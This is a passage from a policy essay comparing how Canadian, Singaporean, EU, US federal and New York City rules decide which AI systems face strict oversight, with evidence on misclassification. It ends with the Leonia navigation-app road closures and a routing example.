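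But the trade-off question is about trade-offs between clients and the programme, not between different groups of clients. Departments answer it in free text, with no options to score, so a troubling answer probably doesn't raise the level. Another question asks how serious it would be if the system "wrongfully included or overlooked" people. Moving a threshold to reduce one of these errors increases the other, but the question combines them, so a department can answer it without saying which error it considered worse. The questionnaire also asks whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race, but not whether the quantity being predicted is a good proxy for the programme's aim. The American health software that predicted costs instead of illness used a bad proxy of this second kind, although Canada's question about performance across different groups might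 have exposed the fault.

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question chooses the option with the lowest score. A team that has studied its system less could therefore have fewer duties.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one claims-workload system report a low score of 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire. This put the system at Level I, so it needed no peer review, no analysis of how it might affect different groups, and no public notice. The assessment mentions a change to the workload process that gives priority to active claims. That may well be sensible, but presumably people with other claims wait longer.

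### A test on single actions

AI agents are programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, such as ordering stock or booking deliveries. One agent may take both trivial and serious actions within a minute, so a single tier for the whole system can be too strict for some actions and too lax for others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), still recommends that organisations assess the overall risk of each use, but also that they decide which individual actions need a person's approval. The framework, published in January and updated in June, is guidance with no legal force.

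The framework suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as a final decision in health care; for irreversible ones, such as making a payment or deleting data permanently; and for unusual behaviour. Users can also add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price.

Dayos, a software company featured in the framework, took a similar approach to its own IT support. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The method is sensible for work like this because nearly everyone involved wants the same result.

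The framework is less suited to choices that divide people. Its example of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route "twice as long as the median distance". A person checking that route might catch a mapping error. But the standard is the usual route, so if the agent sends a hundred vans a day down the same residential street, each trip looks normal and nobody has to approve it. Each delivery is also minor and over within minutes, so it probably wouldn't meet the tests for high stakes or irreversibility either.

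The framework treats conflicting goals as a fault in coordination between agents. In its example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Engineers can stop the two from working against each other, but the company still has to decide how generous to be to its customers.

### The case for short lists

The main argument for a short list is that people can predict how a product will be classified. The maker of a spam filter can read Annex III in a few minutes and be fairly sure whether the filter counts as high-risk before writing any code. If the strict tier covered every value-laden decision, somebody would have to judge, for each product, whether reasonable people could disagree about its decisions. Companies would pay for that judgment even when the answer was no. Anyone can also see what a list omits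 and campaign to add a use they think is missing.

Heavy duties can also make a law lose political support. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that many in the technology industry expected Colorado's 2024 law to make companies avoid the state. "It was pretty aggressive," Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader and a sponsor of the new law, told CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). But the replacement keeps a broad scope and mainly cuts the duties, so the episode shows more about the political effects of heavy duties than about how long a list of high-risk decisions should be.

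Defenders can add that other laws usually cover uses outside the strict tier, and that where those laws already address the risk, a second set of duties mostly adds paperwork. Colorado's statute leaves discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law in place, and complying with the AI rules is no defense under those laws. In the EU, cars and aircraft have their own approval systems, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery to a similar arrangement. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society. Orrick notes that the AI Office, a part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility under the AI Act for supervising AI systems built into those platforms.

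The strength of this defence depends on what the other laws cover. Consumer law mainly protects customers, vehicle law mostly deals with crashes and pollution, and discrimination law protects people from unfair treatment on particular grounds, such as race or sex. Platform law comes closer because it covers some effects on society as a whole, but that part applies only to the very largest services. Residents whose street has become a shortcut may not be customers of the navigation company, may never see a crash, and may share an address but no trait that discrimination law protects.

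## When may a listed system be excused as merely procedural?

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act lets a provider exempt a listed system from the strict duties if it has only a minor job in a larger process, such as filing documents or finding duplicates. Lawmakers reasoned that such a system does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision and so is unlikely to cause significant harm. For example, software that sorts visa applicants' papers into folders may be exempt, even though software that assesses their applications is high-risk.

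The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give the most detailed account of this exemption, known as the filter. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not seem to have adopted one yet. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Freshfields, says another round of comments was due first, so some of the details below may change.

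### The four conditions

To use the filter, a provider must show that its system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft and the Act's explanatory text.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
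| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting decision patterns | Finding anomalies in how a teacher has graded | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Showing a caseworker the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for the case |

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and nobody separately assesses whether it is risky. The European Commission accepts that a system may qualify "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". It also treats the conditions as exhaustive, so a provider with good evidence that its system is harmless could not exempt it on that ground alone. The exemption therefore depends on the kind of task a system performs, on the assumption that minor tasks do little harm. This takes less work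 than estimating the harm for every product and is probably more predictable.

A minor task can have a large effect on the decision. The Commission addresses this by reading the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them together with the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. On this reading, a provider could not exempt a system that fits the wording of a condition but materially influences the decision.

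The first and last conditions overlap, since both allow software to organise information but not to evaluate the case. A preparatory task has to come before anyone starts to assess the case, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during the assessment. Freshfields gives the example of a tool that writes job descriptions from details a recruiter has already chosen. The Commission would excuse this tool, although recruitment is a listed use.

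Improving finished work means refining it, for example by making a decision clearer or linking its conclusions to the evidence. The system must not alter the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone affected.

The condition on decision patterns allows software a larger role, since its findings may lead someone to change a decision. A benefits office could use software to compare past eligibility checks and find that one official refuses far more claims than colleagues do. But the officials must have finished their assessments, and the software may only compare them with earlier ones. Before anyone changes a decision, a person must properly review both the discrepancy and the evidence behind the original assessment.

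A provider can't exempt a system merely by requiring a person to approve its output. The Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that high-risk systems must meet, so it can't also be a reason to exempt a system from those duties. People's role may still help show that the software's own task is minor. The provider has a good argument if a recruiter reads every application in full and the software only converts them to a common format, but not if the software recommends whom to reject and the recruiter confirms it.

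### Profiling and split systems

Even a system that meets a condition for exemption stays high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work.

Software that checks whether an employer's recent hiring decisions departed from company policy could fall under the third condition. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions, it is profiling them, and the provider loses the exemption. Customs software that estimates a shipment's risk from the container number, route and description evaluates goods, so the Commission does not count it as profiling. Grouping people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling either, provided nobody uses the groups to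 draw conclusions or make predictions.

This bar probably provides much of the filter's protection, because many uses on the list involve scoring people. But a system can favour some people over others without evaluating any of them individually. For example, software that decides which district's applications an office handles first might use only postcodes and dates, and still make one district's applicants wait.

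A provider might also try to divide a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. A benefits product, for example, might have three modules. The first extracts an applicant's income from bank statements, the second compares it with a limit, and the third marks the file green or amber. The first module alone might pass as procedural, but together they show the caseworker who appears to qualify. The Commission would treat the combination as one system if its output materially influences decisions about individuals, and the provider could not then use the filter for any of the modules. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a listed purpose.

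A module can keep its exemption if it is separable and doesn't feed the part that influences the decision. This may be hard to judge when an office buys modules from several companies and connects them itself, because each company knows its own product best.

### The value-judgement test

The Commission comes close to addressing value-laden decisions when it limits what counts as a narrow procedural task. It excludes systems that make a "value judgement" of data relevant to a decision, for example by labelling it more or less useful, scoring it or ranking it. It argues that such systems are likely to have a broader effect on the assessment that follows.

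Its main illustration is software for visa files. The software may scan the documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It could lose the exemption if it also assessed the documents and ranked them accordingly, hid some of them, or suggested how credible the applicant was. This is sensible, because an official with twenty minutes to review forty documents will probably concentrate on those at the top. The ranking's designer then influences which evidence the official considers, even though the official makes the decision.

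The Commission's test depends on whether the software evaluates the material, not on whether reasonable people could disagree about the evaluation, so its "value judgements" are not quite the same as value-laden decisions. A program that ranks a visa applicant's bank statements by how legible the scans are might fail the test, though hardly anyone would dispute the order. Filing applications under fixed headings might pass, even if the choice of headings was contestable. Still, the test should catch many systems that give one person priority over another, because scoring and ranking are common ways of doing that.

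The exemption test catches value judgements only in listed uses. A provider reaches it when trying to have a listed system exempted from the high-risk tier, so the test can't add an unlisted system to that tier. A navigation app ranks routes, which is the sort of evaluation that would disqualify a visa tool from exemption. But if the app isn't on the list, its maker needs no exemption and never has to consider whether the ranking is a value judgement.

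The filter also does not apply to systems that are high-risk under the separate rule for regulated products, such as medical devices. A system that meets that rule's conditions stays high-risk however minor its task.

### What the provider has to record

The provider decides whether the filter applies, but Article 6(4) requires it to write an assessment before launch and register the system in the EU database. The assessment must describe the system's intended purpose, name the listed use it matches, explain which condition it meets and why, and explain why it doesn't profile anyone. If the filter applies, neither the provider nor the organisations that use the system have to meet the high-risk duties.

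In July 2026, the European Union kept the registration requirement, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two of the items that providers had to submit. These were a list of the member states where the system is available and a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk.

The second deletion matters more. A public entry will still identify the condition a provider relies on, but it will no longer give the provider's reasons. A charity that helps benefit claimants could therefore learn that a company calls its product a preparatory task, but not why. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public has no similar right under the filter. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are in a non-public section of the database anyway.

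Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can re-examine a classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. The European Commission encourages organisations buying an exempted system to check its entry in the database, but the check is optional.

These safeguards should discourage the most blatant abuse, but they depend on somebody doubting the provider's assessment, and the public entry now includes less information that could raise doubts. The rules for listed uses haven't taken effect, so we don't yet know how providers will use the filter or how often authorities will overrule them.

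### The American "principal basis" rule

US federal agencies already apply a comparable rule to their own systems under the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the memo, which does not bind private companies. The memo's strict tier, "high-impact" AI, covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, when that decision or action has a binding, material or other "significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services.

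Before launching a high-impact system, an agency must test it, complete an impact assessment, and have the assessment reviewed by someone who wasn't involved in development. It must then monitor the system, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it generally must stop using the system, although its chief AI officer can waive some of them.

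The memo lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits and on people's ability to apply for them. An official who thinks a listed system isn't high-impact has to explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time. Unlike the EU's list, this one isn't exhaustive, so an unlisted system is still high-impact if it meets the general definition.

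The phrase "principal basis" sets a higher bar than the EU's "materially influence". Suppose a caseworker scores each claim out of 100, with up to 75 points for an interview and documents and up to 25 for a computer's assessment, and approves claims that reach 60. The computer contributes at most a quarter of the points, so it is hard to call its assessment the principal basis for the decision. But the assessment decides the outcome for an applicant with 50 points from the caseworker, who will pass if the computer adds 10 and fail if it adds 9.

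FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports criticism of the phrase "principal basis" from two researchers. One of them, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had analysed the agencies' published inventories, in which 110 uses were presumed high-impact but then excused. Many agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, which Wirtschafter called "extremely narrow as a definition".

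Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought the phrase "principal basis" might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler pointed out that high-impact AI often informs a person who then decides, which can make it very hard to tell whether the AI is the principal basis for the decision. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

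The Executive Office of the President recognises this problem elsewhere in the memo, where its definition of AI risks includes those that arise when a system "merely informs" a decision. But such a system can easily fall short of being the decision's principal basis, and then the strict requirements don't apply.

The argument for a high bar for the strict tier is that a low one would cover almost every system. If agencies applied Friedler's question literally, the tier would include the scanner software that turns paper forms into text, the search tool an official uses to find a regulation, and perhaps the spellchecker. Each would need an impact assessment and an independent reviewer, which would leave reviewers less time for the systems that largely determine who gets a benefit. Claimants might also wait longer for tools that could speed up their payments. The memo's stated aim is to keep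 precautions proportionate to risk and avoid redundant work.

This is a good argument for having some threshold, but not for choosing "principal basis" in particular. The EU's filter would also exempt the scanner and the search tool, because neither evaluates the case, while still covering a system that recommends an outcome. Its examples give officials more guidance than the American phrase does. Exemptions are more public under the American rule, though. Agencies must generally publish a summary of each one with its justification, much like the item that EU lawmakers have just removed from their database.

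### One tool under both rules

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications at once and buys a tool to sort them. In the first version, the tool checks whether each form is complete, and the office returns incomplete ones to the applicants to finish.

In the EU, evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits is a listed use. The provider could argue that checking for blank fields isn't evaluating eligibility, in which case the tool isn't on the list and the provider doesn't have to write an assessment or register it. If the tool does fall within the listed use, it will probably be exempt under the filter. The European Commission says that a very similar task, flagging incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them, could be narrow and procedural. The tool also doesn't profile anyone, since it checks only whether an answer is there. The provider would still have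 to write an assessment and register the tool.

A US federal agency would presume that the tool is high-impact because it affects applications for benefits. The agency could rebut that presumption by explaining that caseworkers still decide every claim on other grounds. That would be fairly convincing if applicants had plenty of time to correct their forms. But if a returned form meant missing a deadline and losing a month's payment, the tool's output would be the principal basis for an action with a material effect.

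Now suppose the same tool uses each applicant's income, health and work history to estimate how likely the claim is to succeed, and puts the strongest claims first. Under the EU rule it would be high-risk, even if a caseworker read every file. It ranks applications and evaluates individual cases, so it performs neither a narrow procedural task nor a preparatory one. It also uses personal data to evaluate people's finances and health, which is profiling and would rule out the exemption even if the tool met one of the exemption's conditions.

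Under the American rule, the answer depends on how the caseworkers use the ranking. If they approve the claims at the top after a quick look, the ranking is arguably the principal basis for their decisions. If they examine each file thoroughly, the agency can say that the principal basis is their own reading. The description of the tool would be the same in both cases. The agency could test the ranking's influence by hiding it from some caseworkers and comparing their decisions with their colleagues', but the memo doesn't require this before the agency decides that a system isn't high-impact.

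Both rules are harder to apply after a small change to the first version. The office keeps incomplete forms instead of returning them, and uses the tool to put complete applications at the front of the queue. Say 300 of the 1,000 applications are incomplete, and caseworkers handle 50 a day whether or not they are complete.

| Order | Average wait, complete forms | Average wait, incomplete forms | Average wait, everyone |
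|---|---|---|---|
| As the forms arrived, evenly mixed | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Complete forms first | 7 days | 17 days | 10 days |

The new order leaves the total waiting time unchanged, but people with complete forms each wait three days less and people with incomplete ones wait seven days more. Choosing that order involves a value judgment. Some would call it a fair reward for filling in the form properly, while others would object that the people who struggle with forms may be those who most need the money.

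It is unclear whether the EU's filter would exempt this version. The tool orders applications, which looks like ranking, but it does so by a simple check of a kind the Commission allows. The Act's explanatory text also describes a material influence as one that affects the "substance" of a decision, and deciding a claim a week late may not change the substance. A provider could reasonably conclude that the tool is exempt.

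An American agency could argue that completeness plays no part in approving or refusing a claim. But the order in which it handles claims is also an action, and it bases that order entirely on the tool's output, so it would have to consider whether an extra week without money is a "significant effect". If the agency decided that the delay wasn't significant, it would have to publish its reasoning, but it still wouldn't have to explain why complete forms should go first.

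## How often are systems put in the wrong tier?

No reliable figure exists for how often companies and agencies put systems in the wrong tier. To produce one, researchers would need a representative sample of real systems, the tier each provider or user chose, and an independent judgment of the right tier. Each available study lacks at least one of these.

"Wrong" can also mean either a legal error or a gap in the rule. A legal error is a misapplication of the rule, as when a company selling in the EU registers software that ranks job applicants as a tool for filing documents. A gap exists when everyone applies the rule correctly but a value-laden decision still ends up where nobody has to examine it. The program that recommends which bus routes a city should cut is probably an example, since it seems to match no entry on the EU's list. Better guidance and enforcement can reduce legal errors,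 but only whoever writes the rule can close a gap. An auditor who checks classifications against the law will find legal errors but will count systems that fall into a gap as correctly classified.

### Trials of the EU rules

Companies don't yet have to classify anything as high-risk under the AI Act, so the evidence from the EU comes from trials. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) turned the Act's classification rules into a web tool and studied how 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used it. Users answer questions such as whether the system meets the Act's definition of AI, whether its use is on the high-risk list, and whether an exemption applies. Eleven people each classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched. The other 67 used the tool alone while it logged their clicks, and then filled in a questionnaire.

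Several people in the observed group answered the question about prohibited practices incorrectly because they considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and EU machinery law define differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply it to the AI Act without noticing the mistake. People whose systems had many functions or were still in development were often unsure of the intended purpose.

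The hardest question was about regulated products. To answer it, users have to know whether any of 20 EU product laws covers the system and requires an outside body to check it, which takes detailed knowledge of each law. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned this one.

People opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other kind of help, while references to the text of the Act helped least. Only 9 per cent of those working alone clicked for an expert's contact details, although having an expert available got the highest rating in the questionnaire. In a follow-up survey of the observed group, half agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

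Schnitzer and colleagues saw people misclassify systems but did not publish a count, so their trial shows sources of error but not an error rate. They mention an earlier team that focused on accuracy, using a draft of the Act. Their participants all came from one industrial company and worked without its legal department, which may make them more like staff at a small firm. They finished collecting data before the European Commission explained the definition of an AI system in February 2025, and well before lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. These changes may have cleared up some of the confusion, though new wording can also cause new confusion.

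Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a language model on 339 short descriptions of imaginary AI systems. The model looked up relevant articles of the Act and assigned each system to one of four tiers. The researchers call one tier "limited" and base it mainly on the Act's transparency rules.

| Tier | Descriptions | Share the model recognised | Share of its labels that were right | F1 score |
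|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The F1 score is twice the product of the two percentages divided by their sum, so a model needs to do well on both to score near 1. This model missed about one in eight of the high-risk systems. It did much worse on the 99 minimal-risk systems, recognising only about 29 of them, and seems to have labelled most of the rest "limited".

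But another language model wrote each description to fit a given tier, and the researchers treated that tier as correct without having a lawyer decide. They also based their limited tier partly on the Act's data governance rules, which apply to high-risk systems. The blurred boundary between the limited and minimal tiers may therefore reflect the benchmark's definitions as much as the law.

In the higher-risk tiers, Davvetas and colleagues found a few descriptions that could belong in more than one tier. One described a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, which might be high-risk or prohibited. Another described a system that uses "barely perceptible visual prompts" to sell subscription upgrades, and the Act doesn't make clear when such a prompt becomes subliminal. A stronger model would probably match the benchmark's labels more often, but that wouldn't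 show that the labels were right.

### What US agencies decided about their own systems

The federal government's inventory covers real systems that agencies classified themselves. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 3,611 reported uses for 2025. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the same totals. The 445 exclude 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then excused.

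The 110 exceptions are at least about a fifth of the uses that OMB's memo presumes to be high-impact. That share is for the case where all 445 high-impact uses were of the presumed kinds, which would bring the total of presumed uses to 555. If some were not, the share is higher.

The proportion of high-impact uses also varies greatly between agencies.

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
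|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Differences in the agencies' work explain some of this. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight. It had identified three uses as potentially high-impact, but concluded after an assessment that they didn't meet the criteria.

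The health department's figure is harder to explain, because the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes diagnosing patients and allocating care under public insurance. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the department presumed 13 more uses to be high-impact but then decided they weren't. It gave four uses one of the stricter labels in 2024 but listed none of them as high-impact in 2025.

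One of the four extracts details about parents from the notices that border officials send when they separate a child from its family. The department now says the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and isn't a principal basis for any decision with a significant effect. This argument is plausible, and a company might make a similar one under the EU's exemption for procedural tasks.

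Another of the four processed reports about the safety of children whom the department had released from its care. Hundreds arrived every day, too many for the staff to read. In 2024 the department said in its entry that the software would recommend which reports to prioritise. A very similar entry for 2025, under a different title, describes software that extracts data and checks whether the forms are complete, and doesn't mention priorities. If the department dropped the ranking, the lower label may be right. If the software still influences which reports staff read first, it also influences which children wait longer for someone to read the reports about them. The inventory doesn't show which is true, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. FedScoop considers it unclear whether the department has misclassified anything.

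Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a strict label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained one. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. However, the Trump administration had replaced the Biden administration's labels between the two inventories. According to Brookings, the 2024 test was whether a system would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so some agencies may have downgraded a system because the test had changed.

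### Labels that changed around a deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the memo's safeguards to high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared the inventories that agencies posted around that date with their earlier ones. The Environmental Protection Agency had removed the high-impact label from a records management system. The Department of Energy had removed it from two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, which exempted them from the safeguards. Veterans Affairs kept the label on 90 deployed uses and reported on their safeguards, but it retired four others or moved them back to "pre-deployment", where the requirements don't apply.

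The Environmental Protection Agency said it was confirming the status of its AI uses and applying the necessary oversight. The Department of Energy didn't respond. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect avoidance, but the deadline may instead have made officials check their labels carefully for the first time. A general office assistant like Copilot may never have belonged in the strict tier.

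Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department's border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had written about the safeguards. The department also downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, saying it was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. It moved one airport security tool up to high-impact.

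The unexplained deletion is the most troubling of these changes because it left the public with less information about a system the agency had previously considered high-impact. But we can't tell from the inventory how many of the downgrades were legal errors. Someone outside the agencies would have to examine the systems and how officials use them to find out.

### Employers who decide whether a law covers them

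New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to commission an independent audit every year, post the results, and notify applicants. The audit compares how the software treats people of different races and sexes. The law has no tiers, but deciding whether it applies is similar to self-classification.

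The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer knows how much weight it gives the score, but applicants usually don't.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers in late 2023, looking for the required documents as a job seeker would and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After verifying the results and contacting the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

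The other 95 per cent may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their use of it fell outside the rules, sent notices only to people who applied, or still been looking for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply.

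In a related study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a system the law covered and then declined to post it. The audits that employers did post give each group's selection rate as a fraction of the highest group's. A figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 figures were that low. Employers with bad results may be keeping them private, although the students' search can't prove that.

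The sample is also limited because it consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it mostly represents professional jobs. The search took place within months of the law taking effect. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found 44 public audit reports as of early November 2024, which suggests some growth. We can't calculate a compliance rate from that count either, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

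The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies.

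This comparison comes closer to measuring legal error than the students' search does, since two sets of reviewers looked at the same companies. But the 17 instances were only potential violations, and a missing notice counts as a violation even if the employer accepts that the law applies. The large disagreement between reviewers is good evidence that the city was missing problems, but it doesn't show how many employers wrongly decided they were exempt.

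### Decisions that the rules leave out

All of this evidence is about disagreement over how to apply a rule, or signs that someone is avoiding one. The gaps would remain even if every company and agency applied its rules perfectly.

One of the eleven projects in the observed EU trial was a system that automatically controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in buildings. As with the lift that minimises the average wait, its developer could answer every question in the tool correctly without considering whose comfort the system should favour when people want different temperatures.

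New York's law requires the employers it covers to have their tools audited, but it sets no standard that a tool must meet, and the audit doesn't examine what the tool selects for. An employer could use a tool that ranks people likely to stay for years above people likely to do the job best, tell no one about that choice, and still comply fully.

American federal rules treat navigation as routine. The Executive Office of the President quotes a statutory definition of an AI system that excludes common commercial products containing AI, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report route planning with map apps collectively, alongside uses such as sorting email and editing images, unless they judge a particular use to be high-impact. This is sensible for an official driving to a meeting, but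 it gives the official no reason to consider the people who live along the route.

To count gaps like these, researchers would need a list of value-laden decisions that didn't depend on the legal categories. Official inventories can't supply one because agencies fill them in using those categories, and reasonable people would disagree about some entries in any list. The best available evidence is the history of particular kinds of decision whose ethical importance most people recognised only after deployment. These cases can show that gaps exist and how they arose, but not how common they are, since people tend to write histories of the systems that caused trouble.

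## How did choosing a route become a question of who bears the cost?

A navigation app finds the quickest path through a network, a problem taught in first courses on algorithms. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* (Metz, 2022) describes how the Israeli start-up Waze improved on older devices by detecting traffic jams through its customers' phones and suggesting ways around them. Google bought Waze in 2013 and uses the same technology in Google Maps.

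Navigation apps need many users to have enough data, as *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) explains, and with that many users they change the traffic they measure. One driver who knows a back street hardly bothers its residents, but thousands of drivers bring queues, noise and fumes, make it more dangerous to walk to school, and wear out a surface that the local authority has to repair. Choosing a route still looks like a technical decision, because anyone who wants to arrive sooner can time two routes and agree on the better one.

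### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a borough of about 9,000 people a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had cut through it for decades to avoid the queue for the bridge. By 2018 the police chief, Tom Rowe, was blaming navigation apps for sending thousands of cars a day into the borough, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). He had 18 officers to handle the traffic. That January the borough banned non-residents without local business from most of its streets during rush hours. The penalty was $200 or up to 15 days in jail.

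Rowe told the Butler Eagle that the apps sent drivers to faster routes without necessarily taking into account where those routes went. Rowe also called Waze "extremely cooperative" because it had updated its app to show the closures. Waze could do this without changing what the app minimised, since a closure only removes a street from the available routes.

The ban shifted the burden to other people. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reports that local businesses complained they were losing customers and that the borough promised clearer signs. Jacqueline Rosa, who drove through Leonia every day to get home to nearby Edgewater, sued. She told News 12 New Jersey that without the side streets, "you're forced to get in the New York City traffic" (*Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*). The borough's attorney said the borough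 had never enforced the ban.

New Jersey's transport department joined the case and won. In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Judge Bariso (2018) explained that the ban affected a state road and that the borough had never asked for the state's approval. Leonia passed new versions covering more than 50 streets for nine hours a day, and the state's transport commissioner rejected them without examining the evidence. The Superior Court of New Jersey ordered a proper review in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020). The commissioner then rejected the new versions again, and the court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

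One of the commissioner's reasons was that the state had counted the traffic and concluded that drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge were not the cause of Leonia's complicated rush hours. The borough was still relying on a report from 1998. The best-known case of a town overrun by navigation apps therefore rests largely on what its officials said, which the state's counts contradict.

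The legal test also limited what Leonia could argue. State law does not require the commissioner to approve a local traffic rule unless it appears to serve "safety and the expedition of traffic". Residents could cite slower ambulances and their own delayed commutes, but wanting a quieter street didn't meet either criterion.

### How better routing can be worse for residents

Suppose 1,000 cars have to cross a town each morning. They can take a main road, which slows down as it fills, or a side street lined with houses. With n cars on the main road, each of them takes 10 + n/50 minutes. The side street always takes 20 minutes. The drivers' total time is then:

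total = n × (10 + n/50) + 20 × (1,000 − n)

| How drivers choose | Cars on main road | Cars on side street | Time on main road | Drivers' total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on the main road | 1,000 | 0 | 30 minutes | 30,000 minutes |
| Each takes the fastest route | 500 | 500 | 20 minutes | 20,000 minutes |
| A planner minimises the drivers' total | 250 | 750 | 15 minutes | 18,750 minutes |

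If an app shows each driver the fastest route, cars move to the side street until both routes take 20 minutes. With 500 cars on the main road, one more car delays each of the others by a fiftieth of a minute, or 10 minutes in total, but its driver has no reason to care about that delay. A planner who counts it to minimize total travel time would leave only 250 cars on the main road.

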